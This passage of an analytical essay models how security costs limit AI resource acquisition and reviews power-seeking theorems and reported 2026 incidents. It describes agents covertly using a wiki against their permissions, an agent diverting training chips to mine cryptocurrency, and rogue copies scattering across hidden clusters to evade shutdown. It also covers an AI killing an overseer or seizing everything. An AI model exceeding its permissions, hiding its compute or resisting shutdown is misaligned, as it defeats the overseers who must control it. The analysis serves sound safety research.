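In return for this protection, the customer accepts the provider's oversight. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) explains that providers already collect many kinds of records about their customers, and argues that they could use the same tools to check and enforce compliance with AI rules. It considers it feasible to measure the compute used for large-scale training. A customer renting 10,000 chips is therefore easier to pick out than one renting ten, even where no law sets a threshold.

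A compute provider can suspend an AI's account with a single decision, whether or not the AI's owner authorised the rental. If the owner did, the expected loss may be small. With a 2 percent chance each year of a mistaken three-day suspension, the AI would lose on average less than 0.02 percent of its computing for the year, however much it rents. An AI renting without its owner's authority can't appeal and could lose everything it has with that provider. If providers watch larger accounts more closely, that AI's expected loss grows faster than the amount of computing it rents.

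Customers also bear most of the loss when a provider fails. Amazon refunded customers' March charges after the drone strikes, at an estimated cost of $150 million, but a refund doesn't replace the work the machines would have done. A customer could pay for a backup set-up with a second provider, but the choice is limited, since three companies hold about 63 percent of the cloud market, according to Skopenow (2026), a security vendor.

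When an authorised AI rents compute, its security costs at first grow much more slowly than the amount it rents (an elasticity well below 1). For very large customers they grow almost in proportion, but by then they are a tiny share of the rent. Dependence on the provider is a bigger concern than the cost of protection.

### The cost of being noticed

An AI that uses machines without permission doesn't pay for guards or rent. The main threat to its holdings is that someone will notice and shut it down. Suppose each machine has a 0.1 percent chance of being discovered each day, and that finding one leads investigators to all the others. An AI using ten machines lasts about 100 days on average, and one using 100 machines lasts about ten. Both get about 1,000 machine-days of computing, but the AI with more machines gets them sooner.

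If the AI loses only one machine with each discovery, it does benefit from using more machines, because it loses the same share of them each day however many it uses. The elasticity therefore depends heavily on whether the discovery of one machine exposes the others.

In 2026, OpenAI agents used a German wiki for software developers as a message board. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents were allowed to search the web but not to post messages there for one another. Researchers counted roughly 18,000 posts by agents, about 17,000 of them on this wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

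The agents first managed to post there on 24 May. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, reports that a moderator noticed on 2 June and began deleting the pages. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* reports that, at the peak, the moderator was deleting around 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400.

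Visitors from OpenAI's network appeared on 21 June, and the editing stopped the next day, apart from a brief return in early July. The timing suggests that OpenAI shut the agents down. The moderator had noticed them within nine days but could not stop them, because they were running on someone else's machines. OpenAI controlled the compute they depended on, so it could stop them all at once.

The surge in posts may have drawn OpenAI's attention, but the dates alone can't show that. The agents were also easy to trace because about half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). Agents that were better at hiding might have lasted longer.

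Most of the later scrutiny fell on OpenAI. The company acknowledged on 5 September that its agents had used wiki sites in this way, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges agents' misuse of German wiki* (2026). Nolan reports that the European Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, and that a member of Congress promised hearings if his party won the House.

Smaller traces are harder to attribute. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers have found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites. Most finds consist of a handful of posts, and nobody has linked most of the newly found sites to a company. Many finds also lack independent confirmation, and nobody can count the sites the volunteers missed.

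### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

The second case involved chips. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, an AI agent from a team affiliated with Alibaba. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and signs of cryptocurrency mining.

The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker. The alerts kept returning at irregular intervals over several training runs. When the researchers compared the alert times with records of the agent's actions, they found that the agent was responsible. It had diverted some of the chips to mining, which raised the cost of training. Mining was not part of any of its tasks.

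The agent was using machines that their owner already monitored, so the owner could detect the traffic at the firewall and trace its source in the logs. Recognising the cause still took longer than noticing the symptoms. A larger diversion would probably have been easier to notice because it would have slowed training more, but one incident can't establish how quickly the risk of discovery rises with the size of the diversion.

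### Is scattered compute harder to shut down?

Both cases involved agents that relied on one company's machines. In 2024 METR analysed a different possibility, rogue replication, in which copies of an AI spread and pay for their own computing outside human control. METR argued that authorities would struggle to shut down copies scattered across many small, hidden clusters. The Modern War Institute says the world has more than 10,000 data centres, as well as many chips outside them.

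Authorities can shrink such a population without finding every cluster. If they close 5 percent of the clusters each month and the copies replace only 3 percent, the number of clusters halves in just under three years. If the copies can replace 6 percent, the number grows. METR's argument is therefore strongest if the copies can earn money and obtain new chips faster than investigators can find the old ones.

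Scattering also makes the compute less useful. Chips in one server can exchange about 900 gigabytes a second, while a fast home internet connection carries about 0.125 gigabytes a second. Moving a terabyte takes about one second within the server and more than two hours over the home connection. Scattered copies of the AI can still work on separate tasks, but they would be far slower at training a large new model together. A cluster too small to hold the AI's whole model may not be able to run one copy at a useful speed.

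Copies that share plans, money or software updates need to communicate, and each connection can help investigators get from one cluster to the next. If the copies never communicate, the discovery of one is less likely to expose the others, but they can't combine their resources or warn one another. Authorities also have trouble coordinating, especially when the clusters are in different countries, and the copies might react faster than officials can agree on what to do.

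For compute used without permission, the elasticity is probably above 1 wherever discovering one part can expose the rest. This is fairly likely for agents on a single company's machines and much less certain for scattered clusters. An AI could bring the elasticity closer to 1 by keeping its clusters separate, but it would then control many small computers instead of one large one.

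## Do security costs limit how much an AI would seek to hold?

Security costs that rise faster than holdings eventually make further growth unprofitable. But the size at which this happens is so sensitive to the exact elasticity that it could be a modest fortune or more than all the wealth in the world. An AI may also be able to avoid the limit, for example by dividing its holdings or gaining legal protection.

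### The most profitable size

Suppose each unit of holdings brings in b a year, and holdings of H units cost cH^e a year to secure, where e is the cost elasticity. The yearly profit is

bH − cH^e

If e is below 1, each new unit costs less to secure than the last, so once holdings pay at all, there is no limit to profitable growth. If e is exactly 1, security works like a tax at a constant rate. An AI that pays 1 percent of its income for security has as much reason to grow at $1 billion as at $1 million. If e is above 1, profit peaks when the last unit adds as much to security costs as to income, which happens at

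H = (b / (ce))^(1/(e − 1))

The table uses b = 1 and c = 0.01, so the first unit always costs 1 percent of its income to secure.

| Cost elasticity | Best size, in units | Share of income spent on security at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 39 billion billion | 91 percent |
| 1.2 | 4 billion | 83 percent |
| 1.3 | 1.9 million | 77 percent |
| 1.5 | 4,400 | 67 percent |
| 2 | 50 | 50 percent |

With holdings measured in units of $1,000, the best size is $4 trillion if the elasticity of security costs is 1.2 and $4.4 million if it is 1.5. Estimates of the elasticity of firms' expected losses range from about 0.6 to 1.2, depending on the assumptions, so we can't tell from them whether a limit exists.

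Security also takes most of an AI's income at its most profitable size. The firms in the available records spend a far smaller share, so if they face a limit of this kind, they are far below it. The incentive to grow weakens before an AI reaches that size. At an elasticity of 1.2, an AI with half the most profitable holdings already earns 82 percent of the maximum profit.

The formula assumes that every unit is equally useful. If income instead grows only as the square root of holdings, there is a best size even when security has an economy of scale. With a security cost elasticity of 0.8 and the same values of b and c, the best size is about 970,000 units. In general, further growth eventually stops being worthwhile if security costs have a higher elasticity than the benefits of holding more.

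### The resource balance principle

The same comparison applies to how an AI divides its holdings. Under the resource balance principle, one more unit of a resource should be worth the same in every use. Omohundro applies this principle to everything from computing time to memory, and it applies to protection too.

Suppose an AI has 1,000 chips and uses x of them to guard the rest, and attackers ruin a share 1 / (1 + x) of the output. The AI keeps the most output with about 31 chips on guard, because moving one more to guard duty would lose about as much output as it would save, 0.97 units. With 100,000 chips, the best number is about 315, so the share on guard falls from 3.1 to 0.3 percent. If the attackers grow stronger in proportion to the holdings, the share stays at 3.1 percent.

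An AI facing high security costs might use its existing resources better instead of acquiring more. Omohundro expects such improvements to appeal to an AI because it makes them once and benefits for as long as it runs. But they also make growth more attractive. Doubling the income from each unit raises the most profitable size of its holdings 32-fold if the elasticity of security costs is 1.2, and fourfold if it is 1.5. This assumes that thieves can't use what they steal equally well. If they can, each unit also becomes twice as valuable to steal, and the higher cost of security could cancel the effect.

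### Splitting the holdings

An AI can avoid a high elasticity by keeping many small stores instead of one large one. Suppose the elasticity is 1.5, so that a single store should not grow beyond about 4,400 units. Suppose also that separate stores have separate attackers, and that each store costs one unit a year to run. If each holds s units, the yearly cost per unit held is

1/s + 0.01 × √s

Security cost as a share of income is lowest, at about 8.8 percent, when each store holds about 34 units. The AI can then grow by adding stores of that size. Total security cost rises in proportion to holdings, so the elasticity of cost with respect to holdings falls to 1 and there is no best size for total holdings.

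Coordination costs can restore the limit. If every pair of stores costs 0.001 units a year to coordinate, an AI with stores of this size should stop at about 31,000 of them, or 1.1 million units. That is still about 240 times the limit for a single store. If each store deals with only a few others, coordination costs also grow in proportion to the number of stores and set no limit.

Splitting holdings between stores helps only if the stores are independent. A shared software flaw could expose them all. Some goals, such as training a very large model, also need many chips in one place. The AI must also trust whoever runs each store. Omohundro expects copies to make a system safer, particularly if they are far apart, but he also expects each copy to want to preserve itself, because it is surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

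Even a firm limit on each AI would not limit what AIs hold in total. A million AIs with 4,400 units each would hold 4.4 billion units. A high elasticity therefore makes it less likely that one AI will own everything, but it does little to stop AIs as a group from owning a great deal.

### Removing a threat instead of guarding against it

An AI has to keep up its protection for as long as a threat lasts, so it might prefer to end the threat. In Omohundro's example, a chess-playing robot expects an engineer to keep trying to unplug it. The robot then has a reason to kill the engineer, since that would end the attempts permanently and nothing in its goal counts against killing.

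Rising security costs strengthen an AI's incentive to eliminate threats. If the elasticity of security costs with respect to holdings is 1.2, an AI with 1 million units spends 16 percent of its income on security, and one with 100 million spends 40 percent. At a 5 percent interest rate, ending the need for protection is worth 20 times the yearly cost of protection, or about three years' income for the smaller holder and eight for the larger. Security costs discourage an AI from growing, but they could also make a large AI more willing to attack.

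Removing threats works best when there are few of them. If 100 criminal groups are looking for targets, eliminating one saves very little, and another may take its place. Attacking people would also create new enemies, probably including states. The AI has safer ways to remove some threats, such as fixing the flaw that attackers use or giving the police evidence against them.

### Legal protection as a saving

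Courts and police reduce the cost of security because, as Budish argued, one system of punishment can deter attacks on many owners. Suppose legal protection cuts an AI's security costs by 90 percent in return for a 20 percent tax on its income. The ratio b / c then rises eightfold. The best size rises 64-fold if the elasticity is 1.5, and about 33,000-fold if it is 1.2.

An unauthorised AI can't make this exchange, because asking a court for help would reveal assets that the court might seize. Growth therefore stops being worthwhile at a much smaller size than it would for a lawful AI with the same abilities. This gives an AI that wants to grow a strong reason to stay within the law, as long as the law lets it keep enough of what it earns.

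Omohundro proposes building AIs with cooperative goals and creating laws and enforcement for them, like those that keep most human sociopaths from doing harm. He suggests that a criminal AI might accept law-abiding goals to avoid imprisonment. But if the law makes protection cheap, security costs no longer limit growth much. Taxes, competition rules and the owner's right to take assets back would have to limit it instead.

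### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The formula for the best size assumes that an AI wants to maximize profit. Whether AIs with very different goals would all want more resources is a separate question, which several researchers have tried to answer mathematically.

The best-known attempt is by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They model one agent that moves among a finite number of states, each with its own reward. The power of a state is the average, over many possible goals, of the best result the agent could get from there. For example, suppose rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent can settle in any of n states. Its power is then

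n / (n + 1)

An agent that has been shut down has only one state left, so its power is 1/2. Two states give 2/3, and nine give 9/10.

The main theorem compares two choices. The options after the first include a copy of all the options after the second, with the same structure but different states. For any goal, across all possible rearrangements of its rewards among the states, the first choice is better in at least as many cases as the second. A related theorem implies that, for most goals, an agent that cares about its long-run average reward will avoid shutdown, because shutdown is only one of many places it could end up.

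These results show which direction most goals favor but not how far an agent should go. In the example, increasing the number of states from nine to 99 adds only 0.09 to the agent's power. If securing each state subtracted 0.0001 from that power, the best number would be 99. In this model, a security cost that grows only in proportion to the number of states is therefore enough to limit how many the agent should hold.

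The theorems also treat everyone else as part of a fixed environment. The model could represent theft as a chance of losing everything. But a rich agent that faces frequent theft doesn't have a copy of the options open to a poorer, safer one, so the main theorem would not favour becoming rich. The theorem might apply again if the rich agent could give away its surplus before anyone attacked.

Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at others' expense, but they say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power takes it from others. They also give an example in which moving to the state with more power is not the best choice for most goals. One move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the second move is best for two thirds of goals.

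Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, consider costs more directly. Their agent can take resources from one region of a simplified universe and use them in another. It strips any region it doesn't care about whenever doing so yields a net gain it can use elsewhere, and it trades with the inhabitants only while trade brings in more than force would. However, they assume that nobody can steal resources the agent already has and that having more is never harmful.

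Security costs would change the result only where guarding a resource costs more than it yields. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that costs would protect people, because land is so rich in energy. They estimate that each square metre receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day. If solar panels captured a fifth of that and electricity sold for 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, a square metre would earn about $20 a year before the cost of the panels. Round-the-clock guards for a 100-hectare site might cost $480,000 a year, or about 50 cents per square metre. Ordinary security would therefore not make the land worthless to an AI, though resistance from an army might. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model can include opponents only if the agent can already predict how those opponents will respond.

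### How much power would an agent want?

Thorstad (2026) objects that an agent can find power useful without seeking very much of it. Thorstad would find more money useful, for example, but would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it. Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue enough to disempower humanity permanently. Only the third supports the fear of catastrophe, and Thorstad argues that the theorems do not establish it.

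His Dreamland argument replaces the single shutdown state in Turner and colleagues' model with a huge network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, such as counting different sheep. By the theorem's reasoning, an agent would then choose to go there under most goals. If that is right, designers have an easy way to make AIs safe. But if a sensible agent would see that all the sheep are much the same, counting options is a poor guide to what it will do. Similarly, an AI with $1 billion has far more options than one with $1 million, but most of them may do nothing for its goal.

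He also objects to treating every rearrangement of rewards as equally relevant. Suppose a decent person could help an old woman across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most rearrangements of that person's values would favour one of the three crimes, but that doesn't make the person likely to commit any of them. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to choose good goals, but reply that goals which avoid harmful power-seeking may be hard to specify.

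Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, makes a similar point about Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, which leaves open how much the agent cares about the region where people live. Designers could make it care a great deal, and it would then move resources into that region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had already shown that the agent will still strip a region it cares about if the gain elsewhere is large enough. An AI's concern for people therefore raises the gain it would need before taking what they own.

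Thorstad's evidence that AIs would care includes a conversation in which GPT-4o refused to give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster. The 2026 incidents weaken this kind of evidence, because many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. This shows that a model does not always act on what it understands, although the agents' behaviour fell far short of seeking total power.

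Security costs may never matter for an AI that wants only a moderate amount, because it would stop acquiring more before they became high. They matter most for an AI whose goal has no natural end point.

### When rivals respond

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a weaker version of the idea that power is useful for most goals. He defines power as the range of outcomes, and probabilities of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. When one range clearly contains another, the wider one is better for most goals. But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what most agents would prefer in such cases.

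His proof compares two kinds of power. Suppose there are ten outcomes. An agent can either rule out one and leave the other nine equally likely, or raise the chance of one to 25 percent and leave the rest at about 8 percent each. An agent that finds nine of the outcomes perfect and one terrible should rule out the terrible one. An agent that wants only one of the ten should raise that outcome's chance to 25 percent, because ruling out another outcome would raise it to only about 11 percent.

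An AI with a spare dollar may have to choose between protecting what it has and trying to gain more. Protection is worth more if its holdings nearly satisfy its goal, but if its goal requires a vast fortune, the AI should accept more risk to grow. So two AIs with the same holdings and security costs could reasonably stop growing at very different sizes.

Tarsney expects the desire for power to be more predictable when an agent has a real chance of near-absolute power. Near-absolute power would also remove most of the need for protection. Suppose the elasticity is 1.5 and an AI at its most profitable size earns about 1,480 units a year after security costs. If it took over everything its rivals own, it would earn 1 million units a year and face no attackers. An AI that cared only about expected income would risk all it had on an attempt with a chance of success above about 0.15 percent, while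 an AI that was already close to satisfied would refuse. Security costs can therefore limit gradual growth and still leave an AI with a strong incentive to seize everything at once.

When an agent has many rivals, seeking power is risky and means giving up other good options, so Tarsney thinks the general argument that AI agents will seek power may predict little. This is closer to the situation of today's AI agents, which hold small sums and have almost no chance of taking over everything.

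*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Stavrianos and Turner, 2021) examines how rivals affect one another's power. In games with a fixed total payoff, the players' powers add up to at least that total, and they equal it if and only if no player could do better by changing strategy. Suppose two players are dividing 100 units, and each could win 70 by exploiting the other's mistakes. Their powers add up to 140. If both stop making mistakes, the sum falls to 100, and one can then gain power only if the other loses it.

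As AIs and their rivals become more capable, an AI that tries to take more from them should meet stronger resistance. The result doesn't cover economies in which trade and invention create new wealth. *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, a follow-up, suggests that the scarcity of power depends on how far the players' goals agree. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza would all accept any topping that one of them asked for. Each has complete power over the order, and nobody has to guard it. An AI that grows by creating things its neighbours want may likewise face lower security costs than one that grows by taking from them.

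### Could an AI bargain for its security?

Fighting destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so a deal can leave both better off. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies this standard model of war to AIs that are about as powerful as humanity and have different goals. If each side has a 50 percent chance of winning and war would destroy 20 percent of all resources, each can expect 40 percent from fighting. Both should prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 40 percent. An AI that reached such an agreement could also save much of what it would have spent on protection.

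Goldstein thinks an agreement between humanity and an AI could easily fail. The two sides may disagree about who would win, because AI abilities are hard to measure, or may not trust each other to keep their promises. Trust is harder if the AI is growing stronger. Suppose an AI has a 30 percent chance of winning now but will have a 70 percent chance in a year, and that both sides care about the next ten years. Humanity can expect 56 percent of the resources if it attacks now. If it waits, the AI could then demand at least 56 percent, leaving humanity with at most 44 percent for nine years. Even if the AI gave up everything in the first year, humanity's average would be only about 50 percent. Humanity would do better to attack now, unless it could trust the AI not to use its new strength.

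If the AI's chance of winning rose only to 40 percent, humanity could still get up to 68 percent later and would have no reason to attack. An AI's security costs may therefore depend on how fast it grows as well as on how much it holds. It could reduce them by growing slowly and letting people inspect its abilities. Goldstein recommends that humanity measure AI abilities better and cap how fast they improve. He also suggests going beyond legal protection by giving AIs a place in democratic institutions.

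The model does not apply when one side is overwhelmingly stronger, because the stronger side loses very little by fighting. For example, an unauthorised AI with a few rented servers has almost nothing to offer a state that can switch the servers off.
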